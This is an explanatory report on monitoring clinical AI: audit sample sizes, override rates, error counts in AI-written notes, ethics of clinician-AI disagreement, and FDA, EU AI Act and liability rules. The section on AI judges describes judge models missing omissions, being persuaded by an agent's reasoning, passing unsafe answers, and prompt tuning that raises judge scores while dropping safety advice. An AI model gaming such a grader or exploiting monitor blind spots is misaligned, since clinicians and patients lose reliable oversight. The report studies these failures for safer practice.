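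Small samples can give false reassurance. At Duke, to share a saved Scout task with up to five colleagues, a clinician must show a success rate above 85% on at least five patients. If only five are tested, the task must work for all of them, but a task that works for only 70% of patients has a 17% chance of passing (0.7⁵). Sharing with up to 20 users requires 30 evaluated runs, and even 30 runs without an error can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds. Only two of the 752 saved tasks had completed approval for the whole health system.

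### What complaints and overrides miss

A hospital that relies on staff reports to save the time of reviewing 390 notes may underestimate its error rate. The junior clinicians who looked for hallucinations in GPT-4o's output detected 15.8% of them. If a hospital's staff did no better, they would notice about eight of 50 errors in 1,000 notes and perhaps report fewer, so a true error rate of 5% would look like 0.8% or less.

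Users may also report less over time. In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot et al. found that clinicians sent less feedback on a hospital language model in routine use than during the pilot. Canvas Medical received 107 comments on Hyperscribe over three months, and the share reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%. Shah and colleagues credit the company's fixes, which may explain the drop, but the share would also fall if annoyed users stopped sending comments.

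An override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians reject or change, costs almost nothing to collect. But it measures the AI's errors and the clinicians' behaviour together. The invented clinician from earlier in this report overrode 85 of 1,000 answers. The AI was wrong in 100, so the two figures look reassuringly close. In fact, only 40 of her overrides corrected an error, and 60 errors went through. If the AI then got worse, her override rate might rise, or it might not:

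| | AI's errors | Share of errors she corrects | Share of right answers she rejects | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 40% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Errors double | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| Errors double and she checks less | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% |

In the bottom row, the override rate is slightly lower than at the start, although twice as many answers are wrong.

Override logs are still useful to keep, because sudden changes are worth investigating and the overridden cases are good ones to review. At Mayo, recorded responses to one algorithm jumped far above their usual range. The cause was a new user clicking on the wrong algorithm's results, so the remedy was better training material. The records also left out radiologists who used a result without clicking on anything.

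### Counting errors in clinical notes

A hospital could copy the method Asgari and colleagues used. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 primary care consultations, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They also checked every sentence of the transcript and marked clinically relevant ones missing from the note as omissions. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

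| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 | 0.64 |

The percentages look small because they are calculated per sentence. Across the 450 notes, there were about four major errors for every five notes. That average includes notes produced with some poor prompts. One of the better prompts produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, down from 4 and 24 with an earlier prompt. The fall in hallucinations could easily be chance, but the fall in omissions is less likely to be.

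Audits of tools in use have given very different figures. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that 18% of the evaluated notes had omissions, 11.5% had hallucinations, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm. If the evaluated notes were typical, the pilot produced about 400 notes with such an error. Physicians typically edited only 9% of the text, so someone who looked only at the edits might have concluded that little was wrong.

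Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports that physicians who gave feedback on 100 AI-generated discharge summaries found omissions in 25% and hallucinations in 2%. Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. The studies defined errors differently, so a hospital can't use any of these figures as a benchmark unless it also adopts that study's definition.

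### Using one AI to check another

One vendor's system drafts more than a million notes a week, far more than clinicians could review. Developers and hospitals therefore use AI judges, which are language models that grade another system's output against written criteria.

Fox and colleagues, who work at the AI evaluation company Composo, tested which errors judges catch. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed only by one planted error, and checked whether a judge with access to the transcript scored the flawed note lower. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across eight designs, judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error added or altered something, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. They say this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine.

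Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of those without. If 200 of 1,000 notes omitted something important, that judge would flag about 124, 74 of them correctly. Of the 876 it passed, 126 (14%) would still have an omission, compared with 20% before the check.

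Language models that judge AI agents' actions in the medical record also need the right evidence. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 records of an agent's work and had six open-weight models judge them. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. They were more reliable when they could see the clinical evidence. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance, and made them worse at noticing misreported clinical values. A written rationale may persuade a machine reviewer much as it persuades a human one. The medical model MedGemma was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

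When unsafe notes are rare, a judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss the unsafe ones, just as a screening programme can have high overall accuracy and still miss cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a paediatric system in which judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians. This suggests that they share errors and that adding a second judge may not help much.

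The risk grows when a team uses the judge to improve the system. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a scribe that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up advice, the judge passes the note. A team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one may then choose a prompt that leaves out such advice more often, even as its scores rise. In one study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge and 13.1 according to another. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

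A hospital can still use an AI judge to choose extra notes for clinicians to read, as long as they also read a random sample of the notes it passed. The hospital should have the judge regrade a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded, because the judge's vendor may update it. In an audit of three scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

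### Who does the work

US accreditors now expect monitoring but leave the details to hospitals. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance that hospitals should validate tools locally and monitor them continuously (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*). The guidance also covers the reporting of safety events and is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). In June 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification (Digital Health Insights, 2026). It assesses organisations, not individual products (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026), so a certified hospital may still use an inaccurate AI scribe.

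Radiological societies in several countries have made more specific suggestions, such as watching for changes in imaging settings. Mayo does this weekly, using software that sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside the range seen before. These alerts can reveal a problem before anyone has counted an error.

Responsibility inside hospitals is often spread out. In the 2024 federal survey, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one group accountable for evaluating it, most often a special committee (66%) or department leaders (60%). Several groups can each assume that another is reading the results, so every task needs a named person. A workable division might be:

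| | Routine work | When something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Checks each output before using it, and records why she overrode it | Reports the case with its log number |
| Department | Defines errors and reviews the weekly samples | Judges how serious the error is and which patients it could affect |
| Hospital | Keeps the logs and fixed cases, watches the counts and sets the limits | Restricts or withdraws the system and traces affected patients |
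| Vendor | Announces updates in advance and identifies every version | Finds the cause, retests the system and warns other customers |

A clinician can also run her own small audit. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that she write or dictate a brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's draft, then compare the two. The department's review also depends on clinicians' knowledge. In April 2026, reviewers at Duke noticed that a discharge summary task sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added the doses up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only people familiar with how clinicians write about medication could spot the mistake. The team instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose. It later added the rule to Scout's general instructions, which protected users who had never seen the error.

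For the department, 50 reviews a week at ten minutes each take more than eight hours, or nearly 17 with two reviewers per note. Small hospitals may not have enough staff or patients for this. Ten of them using the same version could each review 40 outputs and pool the results, giving 400 reviews, enough to cover the 390 they need. They would still have to check each hospital's results separately, because a fault caused by one hospital's new scanner could go unnoticed in the pooled results.

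## What should a clinician do when the AI disagrees?

Audits show how often a system is wrong, but a physician still has to decide about an individual patient when the AI flags a scan the physician has already read as normal. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) sorts the published advice into three approaches: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another physician. The paper uses "disagreement" to mean only that the AI's output differs from what the clinician would do, not that the software holds an opinion.

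They test each approach on an invented 75-year-old who arrives short of breath, with mild chest pain and a fast pulse. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. A hypothetical program called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, the physician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. Blood thinners could stop the clot from growing but might cause a serious bleed, and the guidelines don't settle which risk to take.

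### Defer to whichever is more reliable

One reason to defer to a more accurate AI is that it may be more likely to be right when the two disagree. As calculated earlier, if a clinician is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements. Bjerring and Busch, quoted by Pozzi and colleagues, conclude that a practitioner who takes her duty to the evidence seriously will follow a superior AI, although they worry that this undermines patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens find it reasonable for a dermatologist to defer to an algorithm that is equally confident in a different diagnosis, because the algorithm probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

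Pozzi and colleagues object that claims of AI superiority are often inflated, though this objection has less force now that language models outscore physicians on many written cases. Their better objection is that Dr Parker and PE-TER use different evidence. She can see that the patient is stable, and she has heard the patient's fears about bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs. PE-TER compared the patient with others who were "overall healthy", but this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. Accuracy is also a poor measure of a treatment recommendation, because the best treatment depends partly on how bad a bleed would be compared with a clot.

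A defender of deference can reply that Dr Parker should defer only on questions that tests have shown the AI answers better, such as whether the scan shows a clot. She would then add any information the AI lacked and decide with the patient how to weigh the risks. This position is sensible, but it no longer requires her to follow the AI's recommendation.

### Keep the clinician's judgement decisive

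Many guidelines require that a human be able to override the AI. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association both recommend this, and European law demands it for high-risk systems. (The next section covers who is liable for following or rejecting advice.)

Pozzi and colleagues complain that guidelines telling clinicians to overrule an AI "when necessary" don't explain when that is. A clinician who dislikes software could reject good advice. The researchers found few studies of patients harmed in this way, so they cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. Some medical evidence comes from the study of ear images described earlier, in which clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis reached the right one only 32% of the time.

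A clinician with the final say doesn't have to overrule the AI when they disagree. Being able to override it lets her stop an obvious mistake, such as a report on the wrong patient's scan, but she still needs a way to judge when the AI is more likely to be right than she is.

### Ask another physician

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) starts from how doctors handle disagreement among themselves. When two equally qualified doctors reach different diagnoses from the same evidence, each has a reason to be less confident, and they can compare reasons to find out where they diverged. An opaque AI can't take part in that exchange, so a doctor can't confirm its diagnosis if she adopts it or fully explain her decision if she rejects it.

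Their solution is the "rule of disagreement", under which a physician may proceed if the AI confirms her diagnosis but must consult another physician if the AI contradicts it. In a shorter article, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they admit that physicians may be tempted to look at the AI's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics.

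Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too. A physician and an AI may reach the same diagnosis for unrelated reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. If agreement needs the same justification as disagreement, every case needs another physician and the AI saves no time. Pozzi and colleagues add that a mistaken agreement, or "false confirmation", can make a doctor more confident in her error.

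A clinician and an AI can agree and both be wrong, but a colleague asked to check their work should focus on the disagreements. In the earlier example of the AI as a second reader, the clinician was wrong in 71% of the cases where the two disagreed but in only 5% of those where they agreed. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements would show how often both make the same error.

Pozzi and colleagues also raise two practical problems. A second physician might propose a third treatment, and waiting for her opinion could be dangerous because lung clots need prompt treatment. The worry about delay doesn't fit their own patient very well, since Dr Parker plans to wait and watch, which leaves time for a phone call. Delay would be a serious objection if the patient were collapsing.

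### Find out what the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure and want the clinician to ask where the disagreement comes from. The clinician and the AI may have different evidence or weigh the same evidence differently, or their recommendations may reflect different values. In their example, PE-TER's recommendation is cautious about the clot, while Dr Parker's plan is cautious about a bleed. Depending on the source, the clinician could repeat a test, look for new evidence, adjust a dose or refer the patient to a specialist. Dr Parker reconsiders and chooses a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than PE-TER's recommendation.

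A compromise isn't automatically safer, though. A short course still carries some risk of bleeding, and if the small clot needed no treatment, the patient takes that risk for no benefit. The proposal also gives a busy doctor little guidance. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians, who wanted to know how to act on an AI's output and reported little support for dealing with its uncertainty or errors.

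Pozzi and colleagues could argue that a fixed rule would be wrong too often, because the clinician and the AI may both be partly right or both be wrong. They leave explicit criteria to later research, but some follow from probability theory.

### How far one result should move her

Suppose a 45-year-old woman has a lump in her thyroid, a gland in the neck. Her doctor looks at the ultrasound and puts the chance of cancer at 30%, so she would call the lump probably harmless. An AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags it as cancer. (All the figures for this patient are invented.)

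The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more common that result is among people with the disease than among people without it. For a positive result it is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. For a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, here 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. To use it, the doctor converts her probability into odds, which are the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that she doesn't:

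new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. The positive result raises the odds to 3.86, which is a probability of 3.86 / 4.86, or about 79%. A negative result would have lowered the probability to about 5%.

The calculation combines the two opinions instead of choosing one. The doctor's starting probability has the same role as prevalence in the screening example, so if she had good reason to start at 2%, cancer would still be unlikely after the same flag.

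### Counting the same evidence twice

The 79% is right only if the AI's result adds independent evidence to whatever produced the 30%. Here it doesn't, because the doctor got her 30% from the ultrasound and the AI processed the same ultrasound. A harmless lump that looks suspicious to her is also more likely to trigger the AI. The results for 10,000 patients with thyroid lumps might look like this:

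| How the lump looks to the doctor | Patients with cancer | AI flags | Patients without cancer | AI flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 600 | 570 | 1,400 | 380 |
| Not suspicious | 400 | 330 | 7,600 | 520 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 900 |

The bottom row gives the advertised 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. But this patient belongs in the top row, where 600 of 2,000 patients have cancer, which matches her doctor's estimate of 30%. In that row the AI flags 95% of the cancers and 27% of the harmless lumps, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 3.5, not the 9 implied by the advertised figures. Of the 950 flagged patients in that row, 570 have cancer, so a flag puts her probability of cancer at 60%.

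A hospital can find this ratio only if its doctors record their impressions before they see the AI's result. Without such records, a doctor can at least work out a range. Before anyone looked at the ultrasound, the chance of cancer was 10%, and the AI's flag alone would raise it to 50%. If the doctor's and the AI's readings were independent, combining them would give 79%. The true chance will usually be somewhere between 50% and 79%.

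Doctors can normally give full weight to evidence that the AI never had, such as a patient mentioning that her mother had thyroid cancer when the AI processed only the image.

### When a probability justifies acting

The two thresholds for giving antibiotics to a premature baby, worked out earlier, follow from a general rule. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treatment does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when

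p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, which differs for each step. Taking cells from the lump with a fine needle causes a bruise. If finding a cancer this way does nine times as much good as an unnecessary test does harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Removing the thyroid means a scar, lifelong tablets and some risk to the voice. Operating today instead of after the needle test gains little, because most thyroid cancers grow slowly. If an unnecessary operation does 7 units of harm for every 3 units of good gained by operating on a cancer immediately, the threshold is 7 / (7 + 3), or 70%.

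At 60%, the doctor should do the needle test but not operate. If she had counted the ultrasound twice, she would have arrived at 79% and wrongly concluded that the operation was justified.

The AI's flag didn't change what she should do, because a 30% chance of cancer was already enough to justify the needle test. If the AI hadn't flagged this patient, she could have skipped the test, since only 30 of the 1,050 unflagged patients in the top row (about 3%) have cancer. Before spending time on a disagreement, a doctor should check whether resolving it would change the next step.

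### How much weight to give the AI

Combining the two formulas gives a test for any single decision. She should act if

her odds before the AI × likelihood ratio > H / B

The likelihood ratio comes from the AI's record on similar patients. If the AI has never been tested on people with her patient's condition, the doctor doesn't know the ratio, and the cautious assumption is that it is much closer to 1 than the marketing material implies. A ratio of 1 means the AI's output doesn't change the probability of the diagnosis. Most language models have no measured sensitivity and specificity for a given diagnosis in a given clinic, so the doctor often has to judge their advice by the reasons given for it.

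The AI's reasons may matter more than its track record if the clinician can check them. Suppose the AI's output mentions tiny specks of calcium in the lump, a warning sign that she overlooked. If she looks again and finds them, she should raise her own estimate, but she shouldn't then multiply it by the full likelihood ratio for the AI's flag, because that would count the specks twice. If there are no specks, she should give the flag less weight. Reasons she hasn't checked should add very little weight, however fluent they are.

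When a clinician knows something the AI doesn't, it can change either her starting odds or the likelihood ratio she assigns to the AI's output. A family history changes her starting odds. Learning that the image belongs to another patient, or that the laboratory mislabelled a sample, makes the likelihood ratio 1. A general feeling that the AI is wrong changes neither, unless her past feelings of that kind have proved reliable.

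H and B depend on how bad each of the two errors would be, and that depends partly on the patient. A professional singer may regard a small risk to her voice as a much greater harm than her doctor would.

Whether the step can be undone also affects H and B. A drug that she can stop tomorrow does at most a day's harm if the diagnosis is wrong, so its threshold is low. For an operation, H includes any permanent harm to the patient. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, which counts as a harm of not acting.

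### When nothing can be checked in time

Suppose a 58-year-old woman collapses at night in a small hospital. Her blood pressure is too low to move her to the scanner, and the only doctor on duty thinks there is a 30% chance that a large clot is blocking the arteries of her lungs. An AI that reads heart tracings flags a clot without giving reasons, and nobody is available for a second opinion. A clot-dissolving drug could save her life or cause a fatal bleed in the brain, and neither giving the drug nor a long delay can be undone.

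If the drug helps a patient with such a clot twice as much as it harms one without, H / B is 0.5. The doctor's odds are 0.43, so a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 is enough to justify the drug. The AI's developers measured a ratio of 9 at a large teaching hospital. The doctor has seen the same tracing and her patients differ from that hospital's, so she might cut the ratio to 2. That still gives a probability of 46%, above the 33% threshold, so she should give the drug even though she would have withheld it on her own judgement.

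Now suppose she knows that the patient had brain surgery three weeks ago. This makes the drug far more dangerous, and H / B might be 5. She would need a likelihood ratio of almost 12, which is higher than even the developers' figure. She should reject the same flag because of the surgery, which the heart tracing doesn't show.

Doctors won't do this arithmetic while a patient is collapsing, so a hospital that installs such an AI should set rules in advance for which flags justify which drugs, and which facts about a patient override those rules. If nobody has tested the AI on comparable patients, the rule should be that doctors act on their own judgement alone.

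### What to tell the patient

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports that 72% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them when AI is involved in their care. 81% wanted to be told if AI was used to make a diagnosis or analyse a scan, compared with 56% for scheduling an appointment. Only 16% said their providers had used AI, while 46% weren't sure.

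In November 2026, *Healthcare Dive* reported a Gallup poll in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, apparently describing the same poll, reports that primary care clinicians underestimated this comfort by 20 percentage points, with only 36% believing their patients were comfortable.

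The Pew survey seems to conflict with Gallup's, since 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026)). The wording may explain much of the difference, because Gallup told respondents that a clinician could overrule the AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that in the same Pew survey, 47% expected AI to make relations between patients and doctors worse and 10% expected it to make them better.

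A survey can't settle what doctors owe their patients. One argument against routine disclosure is that doctors don't tell patients about every calculator and reference book they use, and hearing that a machine disagreed may frighten a patient even when the flag means little. An argument for disclosure is that patients can't question a recommendation, or supply a missing fact, without knowing where the recommendation came from. The woman with the thyroid lump might mention her mother's cancer only after hearing that the AI had only the image. Pozzi and colleagues add that even a doctor who rejects the AI's treatment may need to explain to the patient the finding that the doctor and the AI agreed on, and how the AI contributed to the doctor's judgement.

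A doctor has the strongest reason to tell a patient about the disagreement when it could affect her choice. The doctor could explain that the lump looked more likely harmless than not, that a program that reads these scans flagged it, and that the two findings together put the chance of cancer at about six in ten. The doctor could then recommend the needle test and say why it is too early to operate. If the AI had flagged a smudge on the image that the doctor could plainly identify, a general notice that the clinic uses AI would probably be enough. The woman who collapsed can't take part in the decision, so her doctor should tell her or her family afterwards.

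Clinicians should also be careful how they describe their oversight to patients. Patients who accept AI only if a clinician can overrule it may assume the clinician will catch its mistakes, but the experiments described earlier show that clinicians often miss them. "I looked at the scan myself before I saw the program's result" is a more useful assurance than "a doctor checks everything", provided it is true.

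## Who is responsible, and what do regulators require?

Patients, regulators and medical boards all count on clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes. In the United States, this reliance can determine whether a regulator examines a product at all.

### The US exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet four conditions:

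- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as test results, patients' records and published guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Image classifiers and software that advises patients directly are therefore always devices. If a product qualifies for the exemption, the FDA doesn't check its accuracy before it goes on sale and leaves that review to the clinician.

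The FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by disclosing the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs about each patient. They should also describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it did in clinical studies, and identify any groups of patients they haven't tested it on. The software should accompany each of its recommendations with the relevant facts about the patient and a warning if any expected data are missing.

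The FDA's examples show that general disclosures aren't enough to keep software from being classed as a medical device. One hypothetical program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is still a device because the doctor can't tell which items in the record it used, how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced its suggestions. Another ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It is a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

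### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. Law firms describe the changes differently, particularly those on automation bias and urgent decisions. Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, says the FDA's analysis of urgent decisions is now spread across two conditions, the one on recommendations and the one on review. Covington says the analysis moved from the first condition to the second and the overall approach stayed the same. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, also find that the move makes no practical difference, because software for urgent decisions already counted as a device.

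The guidance supports both descriptions. Its discussion of urgency and automation bias is now under the review condition, on the grounds that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. But in its list of examples, an alarm for sepsis or stroke still fails both conditions. Sepsis alerts like those described earlier therefore remain devices.

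The FDA doesn't define what counts as an urgent decision. It doesn't intend to regulate a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that this leaves the cutoff unclear between 24 hours and several years.

A more important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation or a risk score, which the 2022 guidance treated as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Several of the FDA's examples are risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger warn that such scores could endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Their worry seems realistic, since Epic's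 readmission scores fell short of the company's own accuracy figures.

Cooley criticises the FDA for basing its concern about automation bias on a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The experiments in this report provide much better evidence for that concern, but they also suggest that having enough time doesn't solve the problem. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

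### Would a language model qualify?

Covington and Gonzalez and Newberger both write that the guidance doesn't mention AI. It does, but only once, in a list of methods that developers might use. Covington is right that it doesn't address chatbots for clinicians, so applying it to them takes some interpretation:

| What the software is intended to do | Likely status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a doctor on metformin, using her notes and a guideline | Possibly exempt | She has time to check the kidney result and the guideline |
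| Do the same after analysing a kidney scan | Device | It analyses an image |
| Advise a doctor whose patient has just collapsed | Device | She has no time to review the basis |
| Advise the patient about metformin | Device | The user isn't a health professional |

One chatbot can do all four. Its vendor could exclude images and emergencies from the intended uses, but doctors could keep asking it about them.

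A vendor would find the disclosures harder to make for a language model than for a program built on one guideline. The vendor can have the model cite the guideline, quote the kidney result and flag missing data. But vendors withhold the training text, and few could report clinical studies for every question a doctor might ask. The doctor would have little evidence of how the model performs on patients like hers.

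The word "basis" is also ambiguous. It could mean an argument the doctor can check or whatever actually produced the recommendation. In the earlier metformin example, the argument about kidney function was sound, but the format of the notes had produced the advice. The doctor could still have used the argument to reach her own decision, which is what Congress wanted. Yet the FDA faults the mammogram program for not showing which variables influenced its suggestions, which requires a faithful account of what produced them. Tests of chains of thought give little reason to think a language model's written reasoning could provide one.

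### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop or sell a system, and deployers, such as hospitals that use it. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess the device.

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and what could reduce that accuracy. They must also give its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". They must describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a black box can comply. The article is closer to the accuracy view than the US exemption is, because it emphasizes a track record more than reasons for each answer.

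*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak requirement, since even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI followed planted errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. For example, a provider that warns about over-reliance still can't stop a hospital from giving its radiologists too little time for each scan.

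Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires hospitals to follow the instructions for using the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A hospital that audits a system once a year would need to keep the logs longer to cover the whole year.

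None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, which include triage of emergency patients. The Act will cover systems on sale before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using a classifier bought in July 2028 without the Act's high-risk duties ever applying to that classifier.

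The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems. They must now take measures to support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

The duties for medical devices may change again before they take effect. Earlier this year, members of the European Parliament proposed exempting devices from the Act's direct requirements and adding equivalent rules to device law. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry association MedTech Europe, replied that device law already requires a company selling AI for cancer pathology to prove clinical validity and monitor its product, so a second assessment would add work without making patients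 safer.

National governments preferred to keep both sets of duties, and MedTech Europe reports that they prevailed. But the July regulation lets the Commission limit duplicated requirements where device law protects patients equally well. A separate reform, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would make device law the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Parliament's health committee has backed that reform with some changes (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament was due to vote on it in December 2026 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)).

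### What medical boards expect of physicians

In the US, state medical boards license and discipline physicians. Their federation, the FSMB, takes the position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that a physician who uses AI is ultimately responsible for that use and "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". The federation also says that physicians need a rationale for following an AI's recommendation, and that following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Physicians who reject a recommendation should document why and be ready to defend the decision.

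The federation accepts that a physician may be unable to explain step by step how a system reached its recommendation, and it doesn't want boards to ban such systems. But it says she should still offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the system got there, and explain why following or ignoring the recommendation met the standard of care.

Physicians can meet the second of those demands much more easily than the first. The doctor in the metformin example can cite the kidney result and the guideline as her justification. If a board asked how the model had reached its advice, she would probably give the same answer and be wrong. A board concerned with patient safety has good reason to ask for her justification, but it gains little from her guess about the software.

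As well as setting duties for physicians, the policy asks hospitals and insurers that choose AI tools to train physicians to use them, share performance reports and review the tools regularly. It asks developers to design tools that boards can audit. Boards can't enforce these requests because they regulate only the people they license.

Later professional guidance keeps responsibility with the physician. The World Medical Association wants a "physician in the loop" who keeps ultimate clinical responsibility, even when a team provides the care (WMA). The American College of Physicians published an ethics paper in 2026 that sets out relationality, self-governance and competence as guideposts (ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026)). The American Medical Association expects physicians to keep their responsibilities even as their roles change (AMA).

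### When a patient is harmed

A medical board can suspend a doctor's licence, but a patient who wants compensation usually has to sue. In a negligence claim, she must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor, and injured her as a result, so a wrong decision alone isn't enough.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this could mean for US doctors. Courts have generally compared a doctor's decision with customary care, whatever the software recommended:

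| The AI recommends | The doctor | If the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | Probably not liable, even if the AI was wrong |
| Standard care | Rejects it and does something unusual | Probably liable |
| Unusual care | Follows it | Probably liable |
| Unusual care | Rejects it and gives standard care | Probably not liable, even if the AI was right |

On this analysis, a doctor is legally safest if she uses AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, so patients gain little from an AI that is better than current practice. But the standard of care can change. Once most doctors consult AI before certain decisions, a court may ask why a particular doctor didn't.

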